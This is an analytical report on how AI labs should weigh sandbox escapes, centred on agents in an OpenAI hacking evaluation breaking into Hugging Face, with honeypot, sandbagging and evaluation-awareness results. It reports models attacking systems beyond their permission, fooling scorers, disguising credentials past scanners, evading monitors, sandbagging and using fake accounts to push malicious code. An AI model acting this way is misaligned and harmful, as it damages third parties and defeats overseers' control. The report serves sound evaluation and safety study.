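Investigators don't need to repeat an incident to establish that it happened. Hugging Face's own records and OpenAI's investigation show which systems the agents reached, and a failed rerun wouldn't change that. A rerun would help show how often the attack works and how much it depended on particular circumstances, which a single incident can't measure precisely.

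Uncontrolled conditions can also hide a model's ability. Nobody asked the July agents to break into Hugging Face or gave them tools chosen for that purpose. With direct instructions and better preparation, they might have done it faster. But they also found leaked credentials that might not have been available on another day. A lab should consider both effects before adjusting the result.

Real incidents can be poor experiments, but they are more realistic than most benchmarks. Harding and Sharadin note that a test is more informative when its conditions resemble those in which people will use the model. Researchers call this resemblance ecological validity. A company's production network, with real defenders and nobody arranging the task, is closer to what an attacker would face than a program chosen for a benchmark.

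A lab can also recover some experimental control after an escape by building copies of the affected systems, telling a model to attack them, and repeating each stage many times. After the July incident, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test of whether models would attack surrounding systems. That test measured the models' inclinations, but the company could build a similar one in which a model is told to break in and scored on how far it gets.

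### Targets the model picked for itself

Another objection is that the target may not have been well defended. This objection is stronger when a model chooses its own targets, because it can try many systems until it gets into one.

In a variation on his darts example, Boylan divides the board into a million tiny regions and imagines a poor player who never misses the board entirely. The player is certain to hit one of the regions, but it would be absurd to say that there was a particular region they had the ability to hit. If a lab looks only at the system that a model broke into, it may mistake a lucky success for the ability to break into that system. OpenAI reported that the July agents also made various unsuccessful attempts to exploit systems, which a list of successes would leave out.

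The best reply is to examine the target. Security experts can inspect its defences afterwards, although its owner may have repaired them by then. They can also list the systems the agents tried and failed to enter. If the agents got past some strong defences but failed against weaker ones, luck or familiarity with certain software might explain part of the pattern. If the agents failed only against the strongest defences, the lab would have a rough idea of the limit of their ability.

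Real attackers also look for weak targets, so a success against one is relevant to safety. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice, and the wording doesn't require a hardened target. An escape could therefore support a High rating even if the defences were too ordinary to support a rating of Critical, the highest level.

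### Hundreds of agents sharing the work

It is also unclear whether the July break-in demonstrated the ability of a single agent or of the group. OpenAI wrote that the agents, by pooling their work, amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". If that is right, the break-in might show what a large group can do but be much weaker evidence of what one copy of the model can do.

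Wijk and colleagues similarly thought that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched some of the group's achievements. Some experiments depended on agents risking failure at their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which a lone agent couldn't have arranged. But most of these achievements involved fooling the test's scorer or building shared tools, rather than getting into Hugging Face. The researchers also warned that the difficulty of these achievements was hard to judge without more experiments, and that the AI agents they used to read the transcripts might have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the work was.

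In their account of the break-in itself, individual agents took several important steps. One agent found the leaked Hugging Face credentials and the way to obtain internal data from the company's servers, and another then ran its own commands on those servers. Both used information from the message board, so neither acted entirely alone. Still, investigators could test whether a single agent, given the same information, would find each of these steps again.

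Some of the benefit of a group comes from saving progress. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, an agent that gets one try at each step succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If agents post every successful step for the others to build on, the group needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in total. One agent that kept good notes and could retry each step would also need about 50 tries, though it would take longer. The group's success therefore comes partly from time and persistence, which a determined attacker could also supply.

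Whether to count the group therefore depends on what users of the model could assemble. The OpenAI framework calls for tests with the best supporting software available, and its Critical definition mentions a "tool-augmented" model. OpenAI also trains and sells systems in which several agents work together on one task. If customers or a thief with a copy of the model could run such groups, capability evaluations should test groups too.

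However, changing the unit being tested between evaluations makes the results harder to compare. If a lab tested last year's model as a single agent and this year's as a group of 700, it couldn't attribute the whole difference to progress in the model. It would need to test each model both as a single agent and as a group of 700.

### A research model or a sibling

A lab may also object that the model that escaped isn't the one it plans to release. In July, most of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called Astra the first model it plans to release at the Critical level, but that description doesn't establish the research model's rating.

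This objection does not hold when the lab is rating the research model itself, because OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development. A model that only staff can use may still attack the company's systems, as the July agents did, or someone may steal it.

The objection is stronger when critics want to apply the result to a related model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. By that definition, even a little extra training produces a different model, and an escape by one doesn't prove that the other could escape. Related models may share most of their training and still differ in hacking skill, because developers often add much of that skill in the later stages.

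Yet labs already apply one model's results to related models when those results are reassuring. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model falls short of the High level, versions the company makes from it by fine-tuning (further training), distillation (training a model on another's outputs) or compression ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. If a good result carries over to these versions until someone has reason to doubt it, a bad result should too.

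That presumption should be weaker for sibling models, because neither comes from the other. They may still be connected indirectly. Wijk and colleagues note that a research model can contribute to products by, for instance, generating training data for them, and that their inquiry did not cover whether this one would have done so. A lab knows how its models are related, so it can best say how much of the skill they are likely to share.

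OpenAI already applies some rules to whole classes of model. Since August, it has required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools that involve models "of Sol capability or higher". To apply that rule, staff need to know how capable a model is, but not whether it has a name or a release date.

The table applies the four main answers to what a threshold rates to the July break-in. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in training.

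| What the lab rates | What the break-in is evidence about | What the lab would still need to test |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint | The exact version that took part | Whether later versions kept the ability |
| A model, including its updates | Every version of the research model | Whether later training made a version much stronger or weaker |
| A family of models | The research model's close relatives, with less certainty | Each relative, on copies of the same targets |
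| Agents with their tools | Large groups of agents that can share notes | What one agent can do, and what a group running the released model can do |

Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays the same across all evaluations as part of the model, and whatever varies as a background condition. They think it makes sense to speak of a new model when the software around a model becomes complicated enough, for example when it links many model calls together. By that reasoning, hundreds of agents with a shared message board are a system in their own right, and a lab could rate that system separately.

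For safety purposes, the most sensible thing to rate is probably the strongest system that someone could realistically build around a given set of weights. This fits OpenAI's practice of testing with the best tools available, and it prevents a lab from dismissing a result because the model had help that customers or thieves could also give it. Under this approach, a product doesn't automatically receive the research model's rating. The lab has to test the product in similar conditions, and until it does, a successful attack by a closely related model is a reason to raise its estimate of the product's capability.

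### Why a clean record proves less

An escape can raise a model's rating, but the lack of one is hardly a reason to lower it. Most models never try to escape, some tests don't give them an opportunity, and an escape may go unnoticed. A lab may also have seen no escapes because its tasks were easy.

Suppose that, over several months of a lab's ordinary work, a model above the threshold has a 10% chance of escaping and a model below it has a 1% chance. If staff start with a 30% estimate that their model is above the threshold, an escape raises that estimate to 81%, as before. If there is no escape, the estimate falls only to 28%, because neither model was likely to escape in that time.

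A lack of escapes is stronger evidence against the capability if the testers tried hard to produce one. Suppose they tell the model to break out, give it good tools, and expect success 90% of the time from a model above the capability threshold and 9% of the time from one below it. A failure would then reduce the estimated probability that the model is above the threshold from 30% to under 5%. But this would be a negative result from a planned capability evaluation, and its value would depend on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities.

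Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model's failures even weaker evidence relative to its successes, because a model can deliberately fail at a task it could do but can't deliberately succeed at one beyond its ability. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a research category and suggests relying on a conservative upper bound for the model's true ability if testers can't overcome it.

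Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the alignment section to acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a model's capabilities, since a model that has never broken out under one set of conditions might do so under another.

A single escape matters most when a lab's case for safety rests on a model being unable to do something. OpenAI's framework gives "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one possible claim, meaning that the model can't carry out the relevant tasks by itself. One genuine escape in 20,000 runs can refute a claim that a model can't get out of a certain kind of sandbox. It doesn't show that the model can escape reliably or that it has reached a Critical level, but the lab does need a new argument for why the model is safe.

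A rating that rises after an escape can come down again. Investigators may discover that the barrier had already failed, that the target had almost no defences, or that much weaker models can do the same thing. Any of these would reduce the likelihood ratio and could justify a lower rating. Several more months without an escape would be a much weaker reason to lower it.

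## Ability to escape and willingness to escape

A model escapes only if it both tries to get out and is able to. Capability thresholds mostly concern the ability, but the more worrying part of an escape may be that the model tried without being asked.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a case that involved both ability and propensity. During a test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox, and it did. The escape is evidence of ability but little evidence of propensity, since the model was following instructions. The model also leaked information without being asked to, which is evidence of propensity.

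### Trying and succeeding

The chance that a model escapes in a given run is the product of two others:

P(escape) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose one model tries to escape in one run out of 1,000 and succeeds in half its attempts. Another tries in half its runs and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Both escape about once in 2,000 runs, but they are dangerous in different ways. A criminal could tell the first model to try every time, and it would then succeed in half its runs. The second would be nearly useless to a criminal, but it could become very dangerous if further training improved its hacking.

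Testers can measure ability and willingness to escape separately. To measure ability, they tell the model to break out, so that almost every run contains an attempt. To measure willingness, they leave an easy way out, don't mention it, and count how often the model takes it.

Thresholds that rate only ability make sense for misuse, because the malicious user supplies the intention. But OpenAI also says a model as capable as Astra could cause severe harm by taking unauthorised actions without a malicious user. The size of that risk depends on the model's propensity to take such actions as well as its ability.

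### Epoch AI's case that the ability was already known

The day after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the research group Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability to do so was unsurprising. It cited several independent benchmarks on which frontier models had already found flaws in real software and used such flaws to get into realistic systems. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular had reported that Sol discovered several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, while attempting one of its benchmarks.

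Epoch AI described the model's choice to attack as a separate and "very important" aspect of the incident. If Epoch is right about the models' ability, the break-in should barely change estimates of what they were able to do, but it could greatly change estimates of what they were likely to do.

OpenAI may have rated Sol only High because that level already covered attacks like this one. It had described High as including models that could develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, so the tests that Epoch AI cites could all be consistent with that rating. Alternatively, the planned tests may have already pointed to Critical, and OpenAI read them too cautiously. Irregular's finding comes fairly close to the Critical criterion for zero-days, but that criterion requires working exploits for many hardened systems, and discovering a flaw is only the first step towards an exploit.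 The first explanation therefore seems more likely for Sol.

Neither explanation settles the rating of the internal research model. The benchmark results were for Sol and other models that outsiders had tested, while most of the agents in the break-in ran the internal model. Epoch AI knew that the internal model was more capable than Sol, but had no scores for it and could not yet have known how much of the attack it had carried out.

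The choice to attack also had some precedent. In an earlier test, AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In June, OpenAI's agents had also taken over the company's package service. The July attack was more surprising for how far the agents went and how many of them took part.

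### OpenAI's honeypot test

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of this tendency from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. For each task, OpenAI set a honeypot, or deliberate temptation, by planting a second flag in surrounding systems that the model had no permission to attack. Taking the second flag required about as much skill as one of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so a model stuck on its assigned task had a much easier way to get a flag if it was willing to cheat.

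At the highest reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of runs, which OpenAI first reported as 56%. Astra made none, according to OpenAI, and solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without the production safeguards against hacking. Astra is the better hacker, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for its result, and the test comes close to measuring willingness alone.

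OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted services and unusually difficult tasks, so a result of zero doesn't show that Astra would stay within every limit. The test can also miss a low rate of attacks. At 1%, 20,000 agents would make about 200 attempts.

Astra behaved worse in a test by AISI, which simulated difficult hacking tasks in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it created fake identities to get malicious code accepted into simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only two of 500 runs. A single figure for Astra's propensity would hide this thirtyfold difference.

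*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that the honeypot set-up was contrived and that Astra probably recognised it as a test. Astra's written reasoning discussed grading in about half the runs, but OpenAI says this was largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible, which isn't the same as noticing the trap. By the post's own reading of OpenAI's charts, only 3.4% of the runs in which Astra left the honeypots alone contained reasoning that seemed to link its good behaviour to being watched. The author suspects that Astra may keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, but the honeypot results can't confirm this or rule it out.

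The post also objects that Astra improved most on the tests that most resembled the July incident. The table shows several of OpenAI's other results.

| What the model did in OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
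| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, without rules on when to ask for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, with those rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The objection is partly right, since the message board test was modelled on the incident and Astra still got past many ordinary warnings. But Astra also improved in settings unlike the one in July. OpenAI built the tests with the automated reviewer and the warnings after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them. OpenAI also says it didn't create training tasks to target the honeypot test, although its training penalises cheating in general.

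### What the production harness changes

OpenAI said in August that a model's propensity to attack surrounding systems "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its technical report and the Codex harness in another, and it doesn't specify the model or the number of runs for the comparison. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but AISI's result with Astra also suggests that clearer instructions can make a large difference.

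A hundredfold reduction is good news for customers, who use the models with these protections, but it is less reassuring about a lab's own tests, which often run without them. Capability tests can combine models that refuse less often, brief instructions, very hard tasks and far more reasoning than customers can buy. Hard tasks and long reasoning both led the July agents to the message board, so a lab's models may behave most recklessly in the tests meant to measure how dangerous they are.

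OpenAI called the July break-in "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long tasks and messages from other agents. But the impossible tasks were part of the benchmark, and OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent. The combination would therefore be much more common in tests of this kind, even if it is rare among customers.

Labs could keep some of the protection during these tests. They have to reduce refusals to see a model's full hacking ability, but they may not have to remove instructions about which systems it is allowed to attack. Such instructions could make a model give up early, so a lab would have to run the test with and without them and compare scores on the assigned tasks. The instructions also wouldn't replace a good sandbox, since the July agents attacked Hugging Face even though their instructions in ExploitGym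 were to use only the specified flaw.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the break-in more a systems problem than an alignment problem, partly because OpenAI deliberately made the prompt and harness permissive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thinks better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough and that developers need to fix how they train models. The harness result gives Haldar some support, because changing the set-up greatly changed the behaviour. But Astra left the honeypots alone even without the production safeguards, which suggests that training matters a lot too.

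### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

Anthropic has also tested whether its models will leave a sandbox when getting out is easy. It weakened the sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The gap between the two newer models is probably too small to mean much.

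These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's 55.4%. OpenAI gave its models nearly unsolvable tasks, which increased Sol's incentive to cheat, but it also planted targets that took real effort to attack, which made cheating harder. Anthropic's figures are more useful for comparing its own models with each other.

Mythos 5.2 appears better at escaping than older models but seems less inclined to do so. For research published in December, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

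The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across the experiment. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, counting refusals as failures would lower the figure to about 16% and make the model look much less able to escape than it is. The 45% would be the relevant figure if a criminal managed to remove the refusals.

A lower propensity also doesn't rule out individual escapes. Mythos 5.1 was much less willing than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions in a simulated test, but Anthropic disclosed that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it wasn't meant to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

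### Models that suspect a test

Low rates in planned tests are less reassuring because models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

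Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to deceive people and recognise evaluations could seem harmless during tests and act differently afterwards. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest effort, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on LessWrong, describes research into Mythos's internal workings, which found that the model recognised tests and changed its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

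Unplanned events avoid part of this problem. The July agents knew they were being tested, but on hacking skill, and nobody had set up Hugging Face to tempt them. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test of its conduct would have had little reason to behave well there. Thinking about how the test would be scored even encouraged many agents to continue the attack.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack a real system that it believes is simulated. This makes the July 2026 incident at AISI harder to interpret. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (about 21%). If it sincerely thought the people were simulated, those runs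 might be weak evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this excuse for AISI by recreating the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says its surroundings are simulated.

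This advice would also apply to Astra's attacks in AISI's simulated tests. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think nobody was at risk, the 12% rate would overstate the danger. But AISI noted that in past incidents, other models had wrongly called their surroundings simulated.

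Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic studied the July incident, but the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

However, a single incident can't show how often a model misbehaves or how often an attack works. Even in the July break-in, some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and one called the work "clearly unethical". Incidents are more useful for revealing tendencies that the lab hadn't thought to look for. Planned tests can then measure how common a tendency is and whether training has reduced it, as OpenAI tried to do with its honeypots.

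### Escapes in the assessment of alignment

A lab could base its capability ratings only on planned tests and count escapes as evidence about alignment and safeguards. The capability rating would determine how strong the safeguards need to be, and an escape would help show whether the existing ones are good enough. This has a clear advantage when the ability was already known, as Epoch AI argued it was in July, because the lab could respond to the model's conduct without pretending to have learned much about the model's hacking skill.

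Labs can already rate a model's ability to escape and its willingness to escape separately. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

The main objection is that an escape may have no definite consequence if only ability can trigger a framework's duties. Suppose two models are both rated High in cybersecurity, and one attacks forbidden systems in half its test runs while the other never does. Both face the same basic requirements because their capability rating is the same. The difference in conduct has some effect under OpenAI's framework, because when there is evidence that a High model undermines safeguards, the company must show that its protections would still work. But the framework sets no level of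 bad conduct at which development must stop.

OpenAI has since added a separate check on conduct. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it internally, and OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period. A check like this can stop a model even if its capability rating hasn't changed. However, it relies on planned tests, which a model may recognise. A lab that ignored escapes would therefore leave out some of its best evidence about conduct.

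Adding propensity to the capability threshold would be a riskier way to make escapes count. A lab might then argue that a very able model deserved a lower rating because it rarely misbehaved. If the right system prompt can make attacks a hundred times less common, the lab could use that prompt to lower the model's rating without making the model any less able to hack. Someone who stole the model could leave out the prompt.

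## How labs have used or left out incidents in their risk ratings

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what risks they found. In public cases, labs have used escapes to strengthen safeguards and design new tests of model behavior, but have based capability ratings on planned tests. No lab is known to have raised a model's published capability rating because the model escaped. Labs' reasons for this vary by case, and some are good.

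### OpenAI's o1 and a broken test

In September 2024 OpenAI gave o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, a capture-the-flag task whose target machine failed to start because of a bug. While looking for the cause, the model found that the testers had accidentally given it access to the software that managed the test's machines. It used that software to start a new copy of the target and obtain the flag.

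OpenAI rated o1-preview Low in cybersecurity, the lowest of its four levels at the time. The model had solved about a quarter of the high-school-level hacking tasks and almost none of the harder ones. OpenAI concluded that the model didn't advance real-world exploitation enough to rate Medium. OpenAI disclosed the workaround in the same system card, but as an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. It considered the behaviour harmless troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gained extra access when its goal proved impossible.

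Leaving the event out of the rating was reasonable because the broken target and the open management software were both faults in the test harness. The model had no working barrier to get past, and the step it took would be routine for a system administrator. The event was better evidence of how a model might respond to an impossible task, which became a much bigger problem in July 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

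In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox. The escape was partly planned, because a simulated user had asked for it. The model was working in a system that could reach only a few approved services, and it gained broad internet access. It then posted details of what it had done on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic acknowledged that the escape showed a potentially dangerous ability to get around safeguards, though the model couldn't reach its own weights. The system card's alignment section discusses the episode among rare cases of reckless behaviour by earlier versions of the model. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

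The escape could not have raised a cybersecurity rating, since Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic still withheld the model from general release because of its hacking skill, and said the policy hadn't required this. The escape may also have influenced that decision, but outsiders can't tell how much weight Anthropic gave it.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

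On 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it published an account of a different model that had got out of its sandbox. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got past the block on outside access, and submitted its results to a public GitHub project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the technique and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions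 from a test's scoring system and disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole course of work instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, including a failed attempt to enter other employees' computing environments. OpenAI then restored limited access.

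The company gave no capability rating in this account. It attributed the escape to persistence, but it also reported that earlier models had failed to find weaknesses in the sandbox and given up on posting to GitHub. Investigators need this kind of comparison with weaker models, which suggests here that the new model could do something its predecessors couldn't, or that it kept trying long enough to succeed.

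OpenAI may have rated the model privately. The Preparedness Framework covers internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and a model that settled a decades-old mathematical problem may well qualify. But OpenAI didn't publish how much hacking ability the new safeguards had to contain, so outsiders can't judge whether the safeguards were strong enough for the model's return.

### GPT-5.6 and the June takeover

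OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity just before the break-in. *GPT-5.6 Security* (Pignati, 2026) dates the first version of the system card to 26 June, when OpenAI was previewing the three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with a small group of trusted partners. On the same day, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the company's software package service.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, left the rating unchanged. By then the company's security staff knew of the takeover, but OpenAI didn't mention it in the card's section on cybersecurity capabilities.

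OpenAI rated Sol High rather than Critical mainly because of its results on an internal test called VulnLMP, in which Sol looked for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol worked for several days at a time and found credible flaws, some of which it could partly exploit, but it never produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judgment, such as deciding which leads deserved more effort.

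Outside tests were consistent with that rating. Irregular reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges involving real software and hardware, including some high-impact zero-days, but none of the hardest ones. AISI found that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences if someone gave it access and told it to attack.

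The takeover doesn't show that Sol's rating was wrong. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the creation of a lasting account to an agent running the internal research model, but it didn't identify the model behind the other steps. If the internal model carried out most of the steps, the event was weak evidence about Sol. A flaw in one product also falls well short of a criterion that requires exploits in many systems.

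However, the takeover should have reduced OpenAI's confidence that its planned tests had found the limits of its models' abilities. In the card's introduction, the company wrote that Sol and Terra "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in its cybersecurity testing. It would have helped readers to know that agents in OpenAI's tests had just taken over an internal service, and that at least one of them ran a model of similar scale to Sol.

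OpenAI's accounts also differ on how it scored ExploitGym, the test those agents were taking. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that a success counted only if an AI judge confirmed that the model had used the intended flaw. In its August summary of the break-in, it wrote that its internal scorer didn't check this. The company may have used different versions of the test. If it didn't, some of the published scores could include flags that models obtained by forbidden routes. The effect on the rating would probably have been small, since OpenAI reported ExploitGym for information only and set no threshold for it.

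OpenAI repeated Sol's rating after the break-in, when it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security researchers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), the company wrote that Sol "was assessed as High for cybersecurity capability and below the Critical threshold". The past tense suggests OpenAI was referring to its earlier assessment, not a new one that took the July break-in into account.

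The Next Web reported that OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6-Cyber a High rating. The company's researchers had used the model to find two previously unknown browser flaws that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's own sandbox. That finding alone wouldn't meet the Critical criterion for zero-days, which requires a model to work without human intervention.

### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

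OpenAI has published much more about its Astra decision than about the others. When it announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, it cited internal tests and expert assessments. It mentioned the Hugging Face break-in only to say that Astra hadn't been involved.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and set out the evidence in the model's system card two days later. The table shows some of the planned tests it reported.

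| Planned test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (solved within four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software of the kinds OpenAI uses in its internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

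The second of these tests, Sandbox Bench, is especially relevant to escapes because it measures, under controlled conditions, some of the skills that the July agents used to get out. Its 22 targets include the kinds of program that run a model's code, read its files or control its network connections, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. OpenAI says other barriers would still contain a model that broke one of these programs.

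OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or direct its research, which matches the framework's condition that the model work without human intervention. Astra completed its first attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra developed a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

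Planned tests can also be hard to interpret. In one benchmark task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI gave this as an example of why it distrusted the model's perfect score.

The company also changed its main test for Critical between the two ratings. It had relied on VulnLMP to rule out Critical for Sol, but then retired it in favour of the newer benchmarks and expert trials. It published no VulnLMP score for Astra.

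### How OpenAI interpreted the Critical threshold

The evidence for Astra's rating is strong enough without the break-in, and OpenAI had a good reason to leave the break-in out because Astra was not involved. But how OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra is relevant to the unrated model that led the break-in.

Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, partly because its own experts had seen the model defeat hardened software in trials where it could use up to 64 subagents. OpenAI therefore didn't treat failure against some of the best-defended targets, or help from other copies of the model, as ruling out a Critical rating.

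Two of the main reasons to doubt that the July attack showed Critical ability are that the defences were weak and that the agents cooperated. OpenAI could argue that an official browser release is a harder target than Hugging Face's servers, or that subagents working for one agent are different from hundreds of agents sharing a message board. It hasn't published either argument, or any other explanation of how the threshold applies to the internal model.

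### Where the break-in appears in Astra's system card

OpenAI did cite the break-in in the card's section on internal deployment. It said that it had introduced strict controls on training and testing because of the incident, then strengthened them when it learned that Astra might be Critical.

The incident also shaped the alignment tests. Besides setting the honeypots, OpenAI searched the models' reasoning for interest in contacting other agents. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. OpenAI is developing more tests of this behaviour based on what it saw in July.

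OpenAI doesn't cite the break-in in the section on cybersecurity capabilities, and it didn't count the July escape as a result. But it did use an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline and doesn't let models install packages during a run, partly to leave them fewer ways out of the sandbox.

OpenAI made the same distinction in August, when it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also describes the incident and Astra's capabilities as separate concerns.

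In its first announcement, though, OpenAI had presented the break-in as evidence of capability. It cited AISI's tests of Sol on long cyber operations and wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". It added that advanced models could find new ways to attack real systems without seeing their source code. Astra had its targets' source code in the later expert trials, so the break-in was evidence about a harder task that those trials didn't cover, although one of the benchmarks tested a similar skill on a smaller scale.

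The internal model that took over the package service on 19 July was more closely related to Astra, as a member of the same model family. But it relied on material that earlier agents had left behind, so its success would have been weak evidence that Astra could find new flaws.

The card also contains a reason not to rely on planned tests alone. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this by choice. This matters little for Astra's hacking ability, which OpenAI had already placed at the highest level. But when a lab uses a poor score to keep a model below a threshold, a skilled escape could reveal an ability that the model had hidden.

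### Whether the Astra pause came late

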